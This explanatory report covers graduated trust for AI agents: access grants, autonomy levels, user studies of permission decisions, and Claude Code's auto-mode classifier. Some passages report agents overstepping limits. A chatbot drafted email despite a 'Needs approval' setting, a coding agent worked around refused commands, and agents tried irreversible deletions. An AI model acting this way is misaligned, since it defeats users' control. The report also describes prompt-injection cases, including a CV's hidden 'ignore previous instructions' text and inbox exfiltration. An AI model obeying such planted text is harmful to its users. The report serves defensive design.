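# Graduated Trust in AI Agents: How People Decide What an Agent May Access

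## What a person grants when an agent gets access

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet, but an agent can also open the spreadsheet, work out which other files it needs and save a corrected copy. How much it can do depends on its access, meaning what it can read, change or send, whether or not it must ask first. Wider access makes an agent more useful but its mistakes more harmful, so people who use agents, and companies that build them, often widen it in steps. In this practice, called graduated trust, an agent gets a little access first and more later based on some evidence, though the hard part is deciding what should count as evidence.

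### One briefing, five grants

An account manager who is meeting a customer on Thursday might want a one-page briefing on what the customer buys, what it has complained about, and what her firm promised last time.

On her first attempt, she pastes three emails and some call notes into a chat window and asks for a summary. The system can't look up anything else, so the summary leaves out the complaint she forgot to paste, but a bad summary is the worst that can result.

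Next she gives an agent access to one folder on her computer. That folder is now the agent's environment, meaning the files, programs, accounts and network it works with. If she is careful, she gives it a copy of the folder inside a sandbox, an environment that prevents the agent from affecting anything outside it. The agent may still delete the wrong file, but she will have the original.

The missing complaint is in her email, so she adds a connector, a link that lets an agent use another service such as email, a calendar or a database. The agent finds the complaint, but it can now also read a letter about her salary, a message from her doctor and whatever strangers have sent her.

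Then she gives the agent access to the team's shared drive and chat channels. These hold shared context, meaning files, messages and records that belong to or concern several people. The briefing may now be better than one she could have written herself, because a colleague had handled the account for two years. But the agent can also read that colleague's blunt private remarks and the prices other customers pay.

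Finally, she lets it send messages and edit records. It emails the customer to confirm the time and corrects the customer's record in the sales database. That database is a production system, meaning a live one that customers or colleagues depend on. A wrong edit there can end up on an invoice before anyone has read the edit.

The task has hardly changed along the way, but the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has, has grown from one bad page to the firm's customer records and everyone in her address book. The order of the steps can vary, and a programmer's agent may edit files long before it reads anybody's mail, but access usually moves from closed copies to live systems.

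### The parts of a grant

A single click on "connect" settles at least six questions: what the agent can read, what it can change, where it can send data, whose identity it uses, how long the access lasts, and which actions need a person's approval.

Reading data and changing it are separate rights, but software often bundles them. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks for applications built on language models, describes a developer who needs an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. The ability to send data out is easier to overlook. An agent without permission to send email can still send data out if it can open web pages, because the address it requests can contain text.

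Identity matters because every service checks which account is making a request. The agent may act under the user's own login or its own account. OWASP describes a bad arrangement in which the agent uses a privileged account that can open every user's files, even though it only needs to read one person's.

Duration is the part of a grant people are most likely to forget. The briefing takes ten minutes, but the email connector may still be live months later. Access that outlasts its task is called standing access. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a choice between one-time and permanent access to information through a connector. Short grants can also cause problems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that credentials may expire before a long-running job finishes, and someone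 then has to renew them without granting more access than the job needs.

A person usually gives approval through a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Anthropic's example, an agent that handles a company's expenses finds that the company pays for too many software subscriptions. The agent may report this without approval, but the company would probably want a person to agree before the agent cancels any.

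Security engineers have an old rule for all six parts called least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An administrator can apply it to a payroll program by listing the tables it needs, which are the same every month. The rule is harder to apply to an agent preparing a customer briefing, because nobody can list in advance which files a good briefing will draw on, and finding them is much of what the agent is for. South says that authorising a flexible agent ahead of time is at odds with least privilege. The rule still helps, mostly by ruling out access the briefing doesn't require, such as the power to delete mail.

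### Access and autonomy

Autonomy is what an agent may do without asking a person first. It differs from access, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because several writers use "agency" for something close to access. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish them in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes. They note that an agent with access only to a calculator may run all day in the background with nobody watching.

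All four combinations occur:

- **Narrow access, low autonomy.** An agent looks at two calendars when someone asks, suggests a free slot and stops. A person books the meeting.
- **Narrow access, high autonomy.** An agent works through the night on copied files in a sandbox, writing and deleting as it goes, and nobody approves anything.
- **Wide access, low autonomy.** An agent can alter any record in a live customer database, but a person reads and approves each command before it runs.
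- **Wide access, high autonomy.** An agent reads the summary of a meeting, finds that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session in all their calendars without anyone having asked.

Both calendar examples come from *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS states that an agent can have much agency and little autonomy, or the reverse. Yet the guide's four categories raise both together, from none of either to limited, high and then full levels of both. The sandbox agent and the supervised database agent fit none of them well, though these are the two arrangements a cautious organisation would most want to consider.

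The supervised database agent's blast radius is the whole database, because blast radius depends on access. Requiring approval makes a bad command less likely to run, but only while the person approving pays attention, and that attention declines as permission prompts pile up (approval fatigue). The sandbox agent may make more mistakes in one night than the database agent makes in a month, but none of them affects anything important.

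People also confuse skill with both. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate an agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can technically do and one for how much it may do on its own. The capability rating sets only an upper limit on the permission rating. They compare agents to employees, who are often able to do something but still need a signature first.

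Much then depends on whether someone can undo the action. At the middle level of permission, Zheng and colleagues let an agent act if a person approves the step, if the step is reversible, or if some safeguard would limit the harm. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository qualifies because anyone can restore the earlier version, but an agent that issues commands to an industrial chemical process does not. The briefing agent's last two powers differ in the same way, since the firm can restore a database record if it kept a copy but can't unsend an email.

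### Why reading is not harmless

Read-only access mostly prevents accidental damage to files, but people may still act on the agent's mistakes. If the agent misreads an old quotation and says in the briefing that the customer will get a discount that expired last year, the account manager may promise the customer that discount on Thursday.

More seriously, some of what an agent reads comes from people who want to harm its user. They can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in that material to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the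 system may do so.

The weakness comes from how language models work. A database can keep commands apart from stored data, so programmers have a dependable defence against attackers who slip commands into a web form. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Its developers can make attacks harder by training it to favour their instructions and by labelling outside material as data, but neither method creates a firm boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that no such boundary will ever exist. He advises designers to assume that the model can be fooled and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

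*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an agent must have at once for an attacker to steal data through it: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may control, and a way to send data out. A mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds private letters and anyone can write to it. So when the account manager connects her email, the most important question is whether the agent has any way to send data out.

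How often this happens is less clear. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that few clean cases reach the public record. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not tried it much yet. Limiting access is justified either way, because the same limits contain honest mistakes.

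### Three kinds of excess

OWASP calls the general fault excessive agency, the weakness that lets damaging actions go ahead when a model's output is wrong, ambiguous or manipulated, for whatever reason. It traces the fault to three root causes.

Excessive functionality means the agent's tools can do things the task doesn't require. Excessive permissions means the account behind a tool has rights the task doesn't require. For example, a tool with only a "read" function may log in to the database with an account that can delete rows. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone checking them.

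One example shows all three root causes. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email whose text leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers a fix for each cause: use a plugin that can only read mail, log in to the mail service with read-only rights, or have the user review every draft and press "send".

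Either of the first two fixes blocks the outgoing mail route, even if the model is completely fooled and the user isn't paying attention. The last is weaker because it leaves the route open and relies on someone noticing the attack. None of them stops the injected text from reaching the model, so the summary could still be misleading. OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, which doesn't prevent an attack but limits the damage.

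Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, and its three listed causes stayed the same. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the project's announcement of that edition (OWASP, 2026) that expert opinion and the incident record agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. Zenity supports the project, so Bargury isn't a neutral source, but his view is consistent with the higher ranking.

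### When the files belong to other people

When the agent works in the account manager's own folder, she bears most of the harm from a mistake and can weigh it against the time she saves. Other people wrote half of what is in her mailbox, so a mistake there can harm them too. When the agent uses the team's files, she gets a better briefing, but the harm falls on the colleague whose remarks appear in it or the customer whose prices do, and neither was asked.

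An agent can leak confidential information without an attacker. Anthropic describes an agent that learns of a confidential decision while helping one department with its planning and later mentions it while helping another. Both departments may have been entitled to use the agent, but the separation between them failed.

Models are poorly prepared to keep that separation themselves. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training, where the model normally tries to satisfy a single user in each conversation. When several people talk to one agent, the software typically puts all their messages in that single user role and labels them by name. The researchers tested 26 models, including in a scenario where the model controls access to a salary database. An engineer asks about possible pay cuts, and the head of personnel asks for the total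 salary bill. The model has to refuse the engineer, answer the head of personnel, and recognize false claims of authority. Privacy violations increased as the conversations went on. The users were simulated, and the test fixed the rules on who could see what. Offices seldom write such rules down, so a real team's channel could be harder for a model to handle.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40% when summarising meetings of several people, even with explicit instructions to protect it. The rate will vary by model, but telling an agent to be discreet looks like a weak control. OWASP instead advises having the file store or database enforce each person's permissions, so that the model never receives records that person may not see. That works while the agent serves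 one person at a time, but South found no widely used protocol for handling members' differing permissions when an agent serves everyone in a group channel.

### Moving from one stage to the next

Each stage of access brings dangers that the previous stage could not have tested. If the agent has written thirty good briefings from the copied folder, that is decent evidence that it can write a briefing. It is almost no evidence of how the agent will handle a hostile email, because no outsider could write to the folder, and no evidence of whether its edits to the sales database will be right, because it has never made one.

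An organisation can promote or demote an agent, widening or narrowing its permissions based on its record. It can also set a ceiling that no record of good performance can raise, which seems natural for chemical plants and perhaps for emails to customers. Neither method establishes how long a record must be or what it must contain. Zheng and colleagues' procedure depends on judging whether the risk is acceptable, which they do with their company's existing risk questionnaires, and they advise others to use their own. It therefore remains unclear what evidence should move an agent from a sandbox to a mailbox, then to a team's files, and then to a live system, or what should move it back at each step.

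## Studies of how people decide what to allow

A user's past approvals are one possible source of evidence for widening an agent's access. For example, an agent could stop asking to read a user's calendar after she has allowed it twenty times. This assumes that her answers reveal what she wants and that what she wants would make a good rule for the agent. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that people's answers are fairly predictable, but they give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

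### Training an imaginary assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 adults in the United States to train a futuristic personal assistant. The participants worked through vignettes (short imagined situations). In five of them, they picked the tools or the data the assistant would need for a request such as booking a flight. In twenty more, they decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of information, choosing one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

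The researchers varied the subject, tool and type of data across 65 questions, which covered eight domains, from entertainment to finance, 21 tools and 142 types of data. They also varied whether the assistant made a mistake, and in five of each person's twenty permission questions it asked for data it didn't need. Every permission question included a warning that this could happen, and participants had answered questions about their privacy concerns beforehand, which tends to make people more cautious. Participants also reported their age, education, sex, trust in AI and experience with it.

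On average, people chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time. In more than half of cases, they wanted the assistant to ask again. Answers varied widely by subject, with "always share" making up 55.6% of answers about entertainment and 22.2% of answers about finance. They also varied widely by tool. For travel requests, people chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for a calendar but only 17.8% for a cloud drive, from which the assistant would fetch passport scans and visa records. A rule as broad as "share whatever a trip requires" would therefore misrepresent the preferences of many people who seemed comfortable sharing data for travel.

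### Sharing too much and too little

Because the researchers knew what data each tool needed, they could check participants' answers. Sharing data the task didn't require counted as over-permissioning, and withholding data it did require counted as under-permissioning. Only 3.0% of participants never over-permissioned, and 8.9% never under-permissioned. Nobody got every item right, and only 18.7% got at least 90% right.

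People shared data most freely when it seemed harmless. They gave too much access in 88.9% of cases involving a workspace name, the label a team gives its area in a program such as Slack. In 46.3% of cases, they withheld a Social Security number that the task needed, and they refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time.

Some of those refusals were probably sensible. A person may prefer to type her passport number herself or do without the service, but under the study's standard, either choice is an error. Over-permissioning is harder to defend because the person gives something away and gets nothing in return.

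Part of the problem is that people often don't know what a task requires. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 37.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. A clearer explanation in the permission prompt would help with the false beliefs, but it wouldn't stop people from sharing data they already know is unnecessary.

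### When the assistant makes a mistake

In scenarios without a mistake, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% in scenarios where the assistant also asked for unnecessary data. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance is a critical factor in how much people let it do.

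People evidently notice some bad requests, but it is still unclear whether they hold them against the agent later. If they do, that would help graduated trust, because users would demote a careless agent without being told to. The experiment compared requests that contained a mistake with requests that didn't, and did not follow how people treated the assistant after they caught a mistake. Someone who refuses to share an unnecessary passport number has judged that one request, and may trust the assistant as much as before. Only five scenarios contained a mistake and fifteen didn't, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the mistaken ones. That may explain part of the fall in "always share", but it can't explain the rise in "never share".

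### How software can predict the next answer

An agent may need several pieces of information for one request, and Wu and colleagues argue that nobody will put up with a prompt for each. They built a permission assistant that answers on the user's behalf, using both her past decisions and those of people who decide as she does. It works in this order:

1. The software records each past decision: what the user had asked for, which tool wanted the data, what type of data it was, and what she answered. It adds her age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
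2. It builds a network that links every user to the requests that user has answered. Each user and each request gets a list of numbers, and the software repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours in the network. People who answer alike end up with similar lists.
3. To guess how a user would answer a request, the software multiplies her list by the request's list, number by number, and adds up the results. A high total predicts that she would allow it. This technique, collaborative filtering, is common in systems that recommend products.
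4. It keeps only the guesses it can make with confidence, meaning those in score ranges where wrongful grants and wrongful refusals both stay below 5%. They cover 35.0% of requests. When the researchers kept the weaker guesses too, the final predictions got worse.
5. It writes the remaining guesses out as text and gives them to a language model, along with the user's own history. If people like her refuse to give a tax program their Social Security number, the model receives a line recommending refusal. It then returns "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score.

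The language model is there partly to handle types of data that no user has answered questions about yet, which collaborative filtering can't do. For example, it can treat a visa number much like a passport number based on the words alone.

This combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, slightly more than the user's own history alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). High-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests.

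Over 100 requests, the figures work out as follows:

| Setting | Decided without asking | Wrong among those | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict every answer | 100 | about 15 | 0 |
| Predict only when confident | about 26 | 1 or 2 | about 74 |

Given the mix of answers in the test, about ten of the 15 errors in the top row would be refusals to share data the user was happy to share, and about five would be disclosures of data she wanted to keep private. She can correct a wrong refusal by sharing the data herself, but she can't take back a bank account number once a tool has it. An agent that needs twenty pieces of data a day would share something against her wishes about once a day.

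For a new user with no history, the predictor was 66.9% accurate. A program that approved every request would have scored 69.3%, because people had said yes in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. The predictor was still better, because it shared only about 31% of what people wanted withheld, while the other program would have shared all of it. A history of just one to four queries raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 points.

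### Which answers are hard to predict

The test used only "always share" and "never share" answers, from people who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. The 85.1% therefore applies only to questions on which people had made up their minds. In daily use, an agent would also encounter cases where people want it to ask again, which were the majority in the study.

Accuracy varied widely between users. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users who were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the fifth who were hardest. For one user, who shared freely in some domains and refused in others, it was 49.0%, about the level of chance.

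Accuracy also varied by type of data. The software correctly predicted every decision about fitness goals, but only 63.6% of those about employment details and 59.1% of those about payment details. It did best on data that hardly anyone minds sharing, where mistakes also matter least. Its mistakes on payment details were mostly refusals, and it turned down 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. Refusing is a safe way to fail, but users of a shopping agent that did this would have to go back to typing in their card numbers.

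### What programmers allow and refuse

Unlike people asked about an imaginary assistant, programmers who use coding agents answer real prompts while trying to finish a task, and the agent can waste their time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions about permissions.

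Nearly all participants (98.1%) were more willing to grant a permission if it only let the agent read. Most also said they were more willing when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%) and when its access had clear bounds (81.3%). Fewer (57.0%) said that trust in the tool or its maker mattered. Participants seem to rely more on limits around the agent than on their opinion of it, which is roughly what a security engineer would recommend.

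When asked what they would never grant an agent, 61.7% of respondents named sensitive data, 58.9% named email or other personal information, and 56.1% named administrator rights over the whole machine. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, though 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other things. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete an entire drive, asks the agent for its reasons and then prefers to do the deleting manually.

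Reversibility helps explain why most of them don't treat deletion as an absolute limit. The same interviewee keeps backups and uses version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action, so that people can focus on the few actions they can't undo.

Fewer than half (47.7%) said they generally read permission prompts carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. More (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may well be higher, since people are often reluctant to admit this. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping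 it.

Trust had a similar effect, with 31.8% saying they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. This is an informal promotion, in which the agent's permissions stay the same but people give fewer of its actions a real check. No administrator approves the change, and the settings don't record it.

Even an attentive user can find that saying no has little effect. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. When a user denies a command, a plain "deny" button doesn't show whether they mean "use a different command" or "don't do this at all".

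Both samples consisted of volunteers from professional contacts and online forums, who reported their habits from memory. The limits they described were for coding agents, and a programmer who would never give a coding agent access to email might still connect a different assistant to the same mailbox.

### Rules that users write in advance

If prompts wear people down, they might do better to decide once, in a calm moment, what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or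 reading the user's private messages.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving each action.** Thirty-four people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Forty-four people had this arrangement.
- **Rules set beforehand.** Thirty-five people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

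People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 39.6% of it, compared with 59.6% for people who approved each action and 53.9% for those with automated review. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant, but the difference from automated review did not.

The rules did badly mainly because 114 of the 140 that participants wrote were "ask", which left the decision until the agent requested permission. When it did, participants approved 66.8% of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, both actions in the test were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any acceptable action. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask".

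People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved each action (10.9 on average, against 18) but approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, so approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Selection explains some of the difference in approval rates, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. It can't explain all of the difference, because even counting everyone in the group, the agent read private messages for 19 of 35 rule-writers (54%), against 35% of the people who approved each action. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky part, but Yan's data can't show whether that is the reason.

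The automated review did better than its score suggests. The model referred all seven overreach actions to a person, and people approved them 46.1% of the time. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task required, including the ride to the airport.

What counts as a failure here is debatable. Calling the airport to confirm a flight was overreach by Yan's definition, yet all 31 rule-writers who saw that prompt approved it, and a user is entitled to accept a helpful suggestion. The day was also fictional, so nobody lost money or privacy by clicking "allow". Yan first assigned people to the arrangements at random, then added more people to the rule-writing group to even up the numbers. The gap was slightly larger before those additions.

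A decisive rule also works only if the software can recognise what the rule covers. Yan built a separate program that reads the description of an agent's tool and labels what the tool is likely to do. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11% but added unnecessary prompts.

### What products let users grant and take back

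People can only choose from the settings a product gives them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They granted each agent some access where they could, set it tasks, changed the settings, revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it. Most of this testing took place in May and June 2026, so the products may have changed since.

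| Product | What users could set | What users could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Turn off an automatic check that sometimes approved actions marked "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to a folder, including the right to delete files | Take that access back from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action | Approve actions in advance |
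| ChatGPT, agent mode, which controls a remote browser | Nothing | Approve or refuse the browser's actions |
| Codex, a coding agent | Prompts, or automatic review by a model | Use automatic review for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most awkward of these for anyone who relies on settings. It created an email draft without asking, although "Needs approval" was selected for that action, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the action as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A person who chooses "Needs approval" expects a prompt and couldn't reliably get one without cutting off the tool, even if the inference was reasonable enough and a draft does little harm. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026.

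Claude Cowork's folder permission is an example of standing access. New sessions start without it, but it still applies when a user reopens an old session. The only ways the researchers found to remove it permanently were to use operating-system controls, where they existed, or to uninstall the program.

Revocation gets even less attention in research. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals turn each answer a user gives into a lasting rule, with no way to prevent or reverse this.

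### Whether to predict or to ask

One reason to predict permissions is that asking users for them works poorly. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or reject each action let through 40.3% of the overreach, even though the session lasted only about eleven minutes and had 18 prompts. Programmers at work face far more prompts, and Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool approve 93% of them. A predictor doesn't get tired, and it can leave uncertain cases to the user, who might read 74 prompts more carefully than 100.

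A predictor trained on people's choices counts as correct when it matches what a person chose, however careless the choice was. If a user has clicked "allow" forty times just to dismiss the prompts, the software will learn that she prefers to allow things. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A predictor could make approvals she gave out of fatigue into a permanent policy, and also remove the prompts that might have led her to notice the problem.

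Vignettes avoid the fatigue because people answer at leisure, but those answers may not match what people later approve. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about hypothetical actions much like those the agent would later attempt. People in the rule-writing group answered "never" to 56 of the overreach actions that later came up as prompts, then approved 24 of them. Either the earlier answer was too strict, because a $12 insurance policy looks harmless once the price is on the screen, or the later one was too hasty. A designer has to decide which answer the software should learn from, and the experiment doesn't show which one people would stand by a week later.

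Asking the user has one advantage that better prediction wouldn't remove. A permission prompt can show the recipient, the amount and the exact file, whereas the predictor works from the user's request, the tool and the type of data. If a user usually lets her email tool use her travel plans, the predictor may allow it again even when a prompt injection has addressed the message to a stranger. A user who reads the permission prompt might notice the address.

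The evidence favours relying on predictions mainly when the data is not sensitive or the user can undo the action, because a wrong prediction then does little damage and people's decisions are most consistent. For payments, passwords and messages to new recipients, it makes more sense to use predictions only to refuse a request or ask the user, not to grant permission. Repeated approvals in these cases can still justify proposing a rule. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about everyone else. The user then makes a decision that she can see, and can later withdraw if the product allows it.

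These findings don't carry over easily to shared context, where the decision also affects other people. Wu's participants decided only about their own data, and Yan's supervised an assistant handling their own affairs.

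## How Claude Code moved from asking each time to an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's own computer, where it can read and change files, run commands and use the network. At first the programmer approved almost everything it did beyond reading. By the autumn of 2026, a second AI model was doing most of the approving in new sessions. The agent could still reach roughly the same things, so its blast radius had hardly changed, but it had much more autonomy. Anthropic chose this change on its users' behalf and published much of its evidence.

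### From prompts to a sandbox

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this rule the simplest possible defence. The rule relied on users being programmers, who can usually tell a harmless command from one that deletes a folder.

Approval fatigue set in within weeks, and users approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's records. Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that used security features of macOS and Linux. Claude Code could read files and write inside the project folder, but it had no network access by default. These limits let it work largely without asking, and Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%.

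Isolation was also a nuisance to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Programmers run into this often, for example when a project needs a new library from the internet.

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with a setting that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and for nearly all of them the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. These users had given the agent more access themselves, often all at once, although they could have allowed only file edits or a few particular commands.

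### Why experienced users stop approving each action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how supervision changed with experience among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

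Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the agent earned this trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when a new model came out, which is roughly what one would expect if people were gradually gaining confidence.

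But habit would produce a similar curve. Someone who has approved several hundred harmless prompts may turn them off because they are tedious, without having formed a view of how the agent would handle a dangerous case. Some of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had grown less careful in a similar way.

Claude Code asked for approval by default, so everyone started on the cautious setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to suit them. Someone who wanted auto-approval from the first day may have taken a few weeks to find it.

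The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users, since they had to average about five sessions a day between late September and the study's publication. If they were more willing to hand over control from the start, the curve would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

Users interrupted Claude, so they were evidently paying attention some of the time, but they may not have been watching for damage. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also have more opportunity to interrupt an agent that runs for longer without stopping, and Anthropic notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input.

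The cautious default probably explains a good part of the rise, but these data can't show how much of the rest comes from trust and how much from habit. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether they turn the prompts back on after the agent makes a serious mistake.

### A model in place of the user

Auto mode arrived on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for teams, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records. It is one of six permission modes, settings that determine what Claude Code can do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them in detail:

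| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude reads files in the project folder and runs read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Claude also edits files and runs common file commands in that folder |
| Plan | Claude explores and writes a plan, but doesn't edit until the user approves it |
| Auto | Claude does whatever the automatic check lets through |
| Don't ask | Claude takes only actions approved in advance, and the program refuses the rest |
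| Bypass permissions | Claude does almost anything, with no check |

In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user or their organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it through. Very broad "allow" rules stop working in auto mode, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
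2. Reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead, except for edits to a few protected files such as the agent's own settings. Programmers can usually undo these edits with version control.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block an action. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), many web requests and changes to files outside the project.
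4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it runs again and reasons through the case before deciding.

The automatic check gives the agent more autonomy than before if the user had been reading every prompt, and less if the user had turned permission checks off.

### What the classifier checks

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Anthropic's examples come from its own incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel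 my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed and past actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. The agent still reads this material, so a separate check scans it first and adds a warning when it resembles a prompt injection.

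Most of the classifier's blocks are soft denials, which the user can lift with a clear instruction. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. A hard denial stays in place whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

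A hard denial sets a firm limit, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that must never happen, because that rule applies before the classifier runs. The weakest option is to type an instruction such as "don't push until I review" into the conversation. The classifier enforces the instruction while the message is there, but Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long conversation.

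### When the user gets control back

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action later. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent loses autonomy only briefly, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the next prompt.

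Commands that would delete the user's home folder or another critical directory follow a separate procedure. The program prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

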